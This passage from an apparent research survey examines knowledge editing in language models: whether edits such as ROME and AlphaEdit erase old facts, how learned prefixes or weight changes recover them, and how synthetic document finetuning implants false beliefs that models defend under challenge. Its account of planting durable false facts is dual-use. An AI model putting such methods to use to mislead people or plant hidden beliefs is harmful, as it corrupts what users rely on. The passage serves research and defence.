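| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
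|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| r-ROME (corrected ROME) | 55% | 64% | 40% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues kept only the prompts on which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the old answer, so these are not rates for ordinary edits. They don't report how many prompts they discarded. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the prompts, so its high rates at least show that it often fails on prompts where other editors fail. The samples are also small. All but one of the percentages for Wikipedia summaries are consistent with a total of 91 prompts. If that is the total, AlphaEdit's lead over PMET is two prompts.

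The problem also appears in two Qwen models and on ZsRE. With Wikipedia summaries and CounterFact prompts, AlphaEdit's rate was 54% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 73% on the 14-billion-weight version. Across all editors, models, datasets and kinds of text, the rates range from 19% to 89%.

Sometimes the old answer becomes more probable than the new one, but the model still doesn't write it. When the prompt repeated the old answer to a ZsRE question, Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in 66% of cases, but wrote the old answer in only 28%. In the other 38% of cases where the old answer was more probable, the model presumably wrote something else.

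### Two causes inside the model

A token's hidden state is also called its residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector already there. Attention consists of several parallel heads, each of which adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's stream. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last token of the prompt.

Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the added text. They then copied single hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

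One cause is in the early layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where locate-then-edit methods install the new answer. Copying the hidden states from this position lowered the new answer's probability. The added text comes before the subject, so attention can carry information from it into the subject's hidden state, where it can interfere with the edit. The old answer still ranked below the new one at this position, so it does not seem to build up there.

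The other cause lies in the later layers, at the last token of the prompt. Copying the states there made the old answer more probable than the new one. The researchers traced this to particular attention heads whose output strongly favoured the old answer. They found these heads by applying the model's final prediction step to each head's output, a technique called the logit lens. The heads explain part of the old answer's return. Switching them off in the ROME-edited Llama lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%.

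Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge. But the prompt includes the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from a prompt. A third answer would be a useful control here, as it would be for the supporting passages in the forced-choice experiments. For instance, one could repeat "German" before the Darrieux prompt.

### Reversing edits in the weights

Altering the edited weights can bring back the old answer even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split the edited matrix into components ordered by size and deleted the largest, where they expected most of the edit to be. Their method requires no training, no copy of the original weights and no information about the edit.

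They tested it on 310 CounterFact edits made with ROME, one at a time. At the best setting for each model, the original prediction returned in 94.5% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 80.0% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% on Qwen2.5. Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. At its best setting, GPT-J gave the new answer in 2.3% of cases, which leaves about 18% in which it gave neither.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* zeroes 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited matrix, using the same pattern for every edit. On edits not used to choose the pattern, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases after this change, compared with at most about 7% before. The original top prediction returned in 60% to 78% of cases. The pattern also worked on relation types not used to train it, though less well on Llama 3.2 (59%) than on GPT-2 XL (77%).

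According to the paper, an edit adds a strong signal at the subject, and later attention layers amplify it until it outweighs the old fact. The later feed-forward layers still contribute much as they did before. When the researchers applied the pattern during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This result fits the explanation, but a random pattern of the same size might also make editing harder.

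Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest. On GPT-2 XL with ROME, their method preserved the model's output for 74% of the edits it was meant to keep, compared with 21% when they deleted the largest components, so edits are at least partly separable.

Losing an edit does not always restore the old answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined edited models after further finetuning. In one case, a model whose answer had been edited from "Paris" to "Philadelphia" answered "London" after the finetuning. The paper reports that models often fall back on a more common word of the same kind, but this evidence comes from a few examples that the researchers inspected by hand.

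### Recovery without changing the weights

These reversals all change the model being tested. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) instead left the edited weights unchanged and put a learned prefix before the question. They used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Efficacy was between 0.85 and 0.97, so most of the edits had worked by the usual standard.

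On average, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80.07% of 1,000 held-out CounterFact facts. Averages for each pairing of model and editor ranged from 72% to 86%. The zeroing pattern from *One Mask to Rule Them All* averaged 73.07% in the same experiments. A version of the prefix made of ordinary text restored 49.0%, which is enough for many of these facts to count as concealed under Dingeto's criterion.

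Two controls support the result. The researchers learned each prefix on other facts and used it unchanged for every question, so it could not contain the answers. Prefixes learned with one editor also worked on models edited with another, with an average recovery of 78.5%. This transfer is less surprising because all five editors compute keys and values the way MEMIT does. The experiments did not include RLEdit or UltraEdit.

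Baser and colleagues also found that the prefix reduced the size of Δk, the edit's contribution to the layer's output, by 64% to 87% in MEMIT-edited models. This fits the equation for Ŵk, since text before the subject changes the key that the edit relies on. But the contribution shrank about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't always enough to restore the old answer.

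### The same prefix in unedited models

The prefixes also helped unedited models. Averaged over all settings, the share of answers that an LLM judge marked correct rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. Baser and colleagues suggest that these models may already contain facts that they fail to retrieve under standard prompts.

CounterFact's design complicates the case for suppression. Its old answers are true and its new ones false, so a prefix that helps a model recall true facts in general will also appear to reverse edits. The question about the asteroid 14 Irene would separate general recall from reversal of the edit, because its old answer, "Aubert", is false. A prefix that cancels the edit should bring back "Aubert", while one that improves recall should favour the true answer, "John Russell Hind".

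Some of the gain probably comes from the format of the answers. The share of replies that began with the exact reference answer rose from 21.1% to 50.9%, much more than the judge's score did. The models evidently learned from the prefix to give the answer straight away.

Better recall cannot explain every reversal, because the zeroing pattern that brought back old answers in edited models also lowered the judge's score for unedited models in 14 of 15 settings.

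Two of the figures for Llama are also hard to reconcile. The unedited model began its reply with the reference answer on 71.8% of prompts with a prefix learned on MEMIT edits, and on 29.1% without it. Its first words with and without the prefix could therefore match on at most about 57.3% of prompts (29.1% where both replies began with the reference answer, plus 28.2% where neither did). The prefix made the hidden states of the edited and unedited models nearly identical when both received it, yet the edited model with the prefix reportedly matched the unedited model *without* it on 84% of prompts. The recall test may have used different prompts, or the recovery score may have used the dataset's true answer as its reference.

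### Stored and retrievable facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured the gap between storage and retrieval in 13 unedited models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They count it as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

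The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. If a model passed each of the four questions for 93% of facts, and its results on those questions were independent, it would know only about 75% of the facts (0.93⁴).

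Letting a model reason before it answers gives better evidence that it had stored the missing facts. By reasoning first, models built to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. In multiple-choice tests, the models also recognized answers to reverse questions about as well as answers to direct ones, although they were worse at producing the reverse answers themselves.

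Even without editing, then, a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it, and an edit may leave a previously retrievable fact in that state. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test could help check this, because its context does not contain the answer. Experimenters could give an edited model the part of Darrieux's biography that comes before any mention of French and see whether the model still supplies "French". Comparing the result with results for facts the model never knew would show how much it could guess from the context.

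### Erasing a fact and changing the default

The learned prefixes contain no answers to the held-out facts. Unless the model can guess an old answer from the type of question, the information must still be in its weights. Recovery on this scale is therefore good evidence that the edits did not erase most of the old facts.

Even when the old answer comes back, the edit may have changed something. It can leave the support for "French" intact and add enough support for "English" to make it the model's default answer. AlphaEdit seems to do something like this. The Llama model edited with it picked the new answer for most of the ZsRE questions in the forced-choice test, yet the prefix restored the old prediction for 85% of its CounterFact edits. The datasets differ, but the results are compatible because the first test measures which answer the model prefers under an ordinary prompt, while the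 second measures whether a special prompt can restore the old one.

Whether an edit should make the old answer unrecoverable depends on the edit's purpose. Youssef and colleagues give the example of replacing Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as chancellor of Germany. The model should keep the old answer as a fact about the past, so that it can still answer questions about who held the office before Merz. A recoverable answer is a failure if the edit was meant to remove someone's private data, but it is useful if an attacker made the edit, because the model's owner can then undo the damage.

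## Whether the model uses and defends the new fact

An edit can serve its purpose even if the old answer is still recoverable, as long as the model relies on the new answer in ordinary use. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They tested whether the model applies the fact in other tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. Synthetic document finetuning often did well on these tests. AlphaEdit did poorly, although it largely passes the forced-choice test.

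### Implanting 24 false facts

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and implanted one false fact at a time. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment against abortion rights in August 2022 |
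| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. For later events the model has no old answer to replace, so success with them is not evidence that a method can overwrite a fact. The unedited model also finds many of these false versions plausible already, because the real events were surprising. (The appendix lists the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers among the false facts. Those attacks really happened, so the list may give the true version of some events by mistake.)

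Each fact comes with a story of several paragraphs that supplies background and evidence. In one story, traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The story credits the discovery to a Dr. Elena Marconi and cites a study of 14 million trades. Slocum and colleagues implanted these stories in three ways:

- **Prompting** leaves the weights unchanged. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that the model reads before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
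- **AlphaEdit** needs short statements, so the researchers split each story into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** used 40,000 generated documents per fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a small set of added weights. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

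### Using the fact in other tasks

Three tests measured whether the model applied a fact when it wasn't asked about it directly. For the false claim about cakes, one downstream task was to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications covered temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. The third test used Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a chain of guesses. In one, the model had to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.

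Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response matched the false or the true version of the fact, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses. Models given the false fact through prompting or synthetic documents usually applied it in downstream tasks, except when it was egregious. Both methods also affected the more indirect answers. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the false facts.

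In the paper's published examples, each model estimated the tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The finetuned model estimated $66 million and cited the Fibonacci story to explain demand for the programs. The prompted model also mentioned the story but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the AlphaEdit model's $23.4 million. The paper labels only the AlphaEdit response as not using the fact. The test therefore depends on whether the story appears in the reasoning, even if the estimate hardly changes.

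The judge's instructions also differ between tests. For causal implications, a response that mentions neither version of the fact usually counts as fitting the true one. For Fermi estimates, it counts as ambiguous and is excluded from the score. Suppose 10 of 100 responses mention 450°F, 10 mention 350°F and 80 mention no temperature. The model would score 10% under the first rule and 50% under the second, so the two tests' rates are not directly comparable.

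A finetuned model might also mention a fact because training made it bring up the topic too readily. One model, trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio with an early version of the finetuning, brought up the story when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this problem by adding the web pages and starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. This taught the model to bring up the story mainly after the marker. They report that the changes had little effect on belief depth, so excess mentions probably don't explain most of the success. But the final models still raised the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model.

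In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts they used. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same story. Greater variety made little difference to how well the models answered direct questions, but it greatly improved their results on the indirect tests. Two models can therefore do similarly well on direct questions about a fact but differ in how far they apply it.

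### Defending the fact

To test robustness, the researchers challenged the model and then checked which version of the fact its answer supported. One challenge was a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. Finetuned models kept most of their false answers, while prompted models gave up many of theirs.

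In the Kansas example, voters actually rejected the amendment, with 59% against. Under the adversarial instruction, the finetuned model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model answered that it had failed. However, the paper describes AlphaEdit as performing poorly across the board, so the false result may never have been that model's usual answer, even without the adversarial instruction.

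In a second test, the model read a text that supported the false fact and was asked what was wrong with it. Finetuned models typically missed the error on all but the least plausible facts. In the Kansas example, the finetuned model gave a confused account of whether a court was still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the false result and corrected it.

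In the third test, Claude argued against the fact over four turns. Finetuned models generally held their position, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. But Claude's challenge in the published Kansas debate is fairly weak, because it questions whether such a narrow vote could have such rapid legal effects without stating that voters rejected the amendment.

Direct evidence had much more effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, finetuned models gave up many of their false answers. But when the search gave the unedited model the false account, its answers shifted about as much for most classes of fact. This suggests that when a model changes its answers to match a text, the change is weak evidence that its stored fact was shallow.

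Longer reasoning did not help the models find the errors either. In a test of six implanted facts, Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, switched between the implanted fact and the true one during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one response it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers tested reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model mostly repeated itself. They suggest that current training may not teach models to question firmly held beliefs, so newer reasoning models could behave differently.

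### What multiple-choice questions add

The appendices include a forced-choice test between the true and false versions of each fact. Its results were similar to those for open-ended questions. Models finetuned on 10,000 synthetic documents scored high on both tests for the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff. Synthetic document finetuning can therefore make a model both write and pick a false new answer, which rules out widespread surface compliance for those facts.

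In a harder version, the model is given both full stories and must reason about which is more likely to be true. Neither prompting nor finetuning scored high on egregious facts in this version. The longer comparison gives the model many more details to check against the facts it already stores.

The simpler test has the opposite weakness, because a model can pass it without treating the fact as true. When the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a false story was true, it scored well on the two-option and open-ended questions. Its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning.

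In an earlier study of synthetic document finetuning, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the two-option test and made a similar comparison with a model given a false fact in its system prompt. The prompted model did fairly well on their multiple-choice measures and worse when it answered in its own words. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that such a prompt does not create a real belief, so a measure on which the prompted model scores highly gives a false positive. The post calls the two-option test borderline and finds another multiple-choice measure almost useless for telling prompted models from finetuned ones.

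These results weaken the idea that the answer a model picks reveals what it holds to be true, since the model can pick an answer because of its instructions and change it when given new ones. The problem does not transfer directly to tests of weight changes, because an edited model has no such instructions to follow.

The two-option test, given before any training, also predicted how well synthetic document finetuning would work. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

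### Reading belief from hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for information in a model's hidden state h. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where researchers choose w and b so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Slocum and colleagues first trained such a probe on 200 ordinary statements about the categories to which things belong. They took the hidden states from layer 35 of the edited Llama model.

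They then gave the model two-option questions with an answer already filled in. For gravity, one version filled in the letter for the inverse square law and the other filled in the letter for the inverse cube law. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. The probe used the hidden state at the last token, which was the answer letter, so this test resembles a forced choice measured inside the model.

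Facts implanted by prompting or synthetic documents mostly passed the probe test, except for the most egregious ones. But prompted models often dropped the same facts when challenged, so passing is limited evidence that a model would defend a fact. The probe may instead detect which answer fits the current context. With chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers, the probe also misclassified many statements for the unedited model, so it did not transfer reliably to ordinary conversation.

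In a stricter test, researchers checked whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They used synthetic documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed merely by detecting synthetic training data.

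These probes identified most of the false facts, but they missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. The misses before the cutoff are stronger evidence of a changed fact, because the model's original training data contradicted those false events. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probes' training, the probes still largely failed to detect two of those five.

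Detecting a fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal or surprising something is, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow topic leaves strong biases in a model's hidden states, which researchers can use to identify the topic. A probe could detect such traces even if the model treated the fact as true.

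The reverse error is also possible, because a probe could fail to detect a false fact if training has made the model's representation of truth less distinct. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts makes true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe in general. Slocum and colleagues' probes remained accurate on facts that had not been implanted, so this is a less likely explanation for their results.

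### Why AlphaEdit fails here

The belief-depth experiments differ from Gu and colleagues' forced-choice test in several ways, any of which could explain AlphaEdit's worse result.

| | Forced-choice test | Belief-depth tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| New fact | one short answer, usually true | a false story with many parts |
| Edits | 1,000 separate facts | many claims about one fact |
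| Main kind of question | pick one of two names | write an open-ended answer |

The best-supported explanation is the form of the facts. AlphaEdit ties a subject to a new object, but a sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" does not identify the amendment. Adding the missing details before the subject changes the hidden state that the editor uses as its key. Slocum and colleagues found that shorter edits worked better, but edits that were too short did not form a coherent story. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

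Plausibility probably matters too, since AlphaEdit also did worse in Jung and colleagues' forced-choice test, which used false facts.

There is less evidence about the other differences. Synthetic document finetuning worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones, but the paper reports no such comparison for AlphaEdit. If AlphaEdit's results on two-option and open-ended questions were as similar to each other as those of the other methods, the type of question is unlikely to explain everything.

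Slocum and colleagues may also have implemented AlphaEdit differently from the original. They describe changing the input-side matrix of a feed-forward network at one chosen layer, while AlphaEdit normally changes the output matrices of several layers. They also used 20,000 Wikipedia samples to protect existing knowledge, instead of the original 100,000. The description of the matrix could be a mistake, but if it is accurate, the experiment tested a substantially altered version of AlphaEdit.

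To compare the two methods directly, researchers could take two copies of the same model and correct the stored fact about who discovered 14 Irene, using AlphaEdit on one copy and synthetic documents on the other. They could then run the forced choice and the indirect tests on both copies, and repeat the comparison with a false one-sentence fact and with a full story. This would show whether AlphaEdit starts to have trouble when the fact is false or when it has many parts.

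### The altered law of gravity

In Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. One of the implanted stories replaces this with 1/r³. After synthetic document finetuning, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the change also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the same model to critique a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it could identify the law as false.

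This resembles surface compliance, but the model has learned more than a phrase, because it has to calculate with the cubic law to solve problems with it. Most likely, the finetuning made the cubic law the model's default in many problems without removing its knowledge of the inverse square law, which the model uses again when asked for criticism.

The wording of the prompt may contribute to the gravity model's criticism of the cubic law. In the published critique prompt, the researchers tell the model that another model with false beliefs wrote the text, then ask what is false. A model that accepts this premise has to reject something. But the Kansas model received the same premise and still defended its false result, so the prompt alone does not force a correction. A useful control would be to give the gravity model a text with the correct inverse square law and ask the same question. If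 it rejected that law just as readily, its criticism of the cubic law would be little evidence of which law it accepts.

### Consequences with no settled answer

Benchmarks such as RippleEdits take a more controlled approach by testing simple logical consequences of an edit. These tests can have short reference answers, so grading them takes less judgment than grading a bakery budget or a trading plan.

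In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generated such questions automatically from patterns in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things. They tested ROME, a form of finetuning and an editor called KN on GPT-2 models. When they edited GPT-2 Large by finetuning, the average word overlap with the reference answer (an F1 score) was 24.6% for direct questions but 0.5% for the related ones.

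These results are weak evidence about whether successful edits spread, because most of the edits failed. No editor exceeded 8% exact match on direct questions. With KN, the overlap was 14.3% on related questions but only 1.3% on direct ones, which is hard to explain as reasoning from the edits. The model could have answered some of the sample questions, such as one about Carl Sagan's occupation, from its original knowledge, and the paper reports no baseline for the unedited model.

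Another problem is that some of the rules are unreliable. In the paper's main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the test requires her husband's nationality to change as well, under the rule that spouses typically share citizenship. This is only a tendency, so a model that still gives her husband's nationality as British has made no logical mistake. One of the mined rules even treats two entries as linked because they have the same thumbnail image.

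Even with sound rules, a false fact often leaves its consequences open. Slocum and colleagues raise this problem with gravity, asking whether the length of a year would change under an inverse cube law. For a planet in a circular orbit around a star of mass M, the length of its year would be

T = 2πr² / √(G′M)

where G′ is the constant in the new law. If G′ keeps the Sun's pull on Earth as it is now, Earth's year stays the same, but Mars's year becomes 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9. If G′ keeps the usual constant's numerical value in metres, kilograms and seconds, Earth's year becomes about 390,000 times as long. The statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law does not determine which of these answers is right.

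The detailed stories are partly a response to this problem, since they can specify what else is true in the altered world. But a model trained on those details may repeat them without inferring anything. When asked whether a finance program should teach psychology, the finetuned model cited Marconi, the 14 million trades and a hedge fund's 23% improvement in accuracy, all of which came from the story. The model applied this material to a new question, but the example gives little evidence that it inferred anything its training had left unstated.

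Edits that correct real errors avoid much of this difficulty, because the facts that follow from the new answer are real too. If an edit corrects the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene to John Russell Hind, then the question of which observatory the discoverer worked at has a correct answer. Researchers could first check that the unedited model knows where Hind worked, and leave that detail out of the training documents. If the edited model then answered correctly when the question named only the asteroid, that would show it had connected the new fact to something it already knew.
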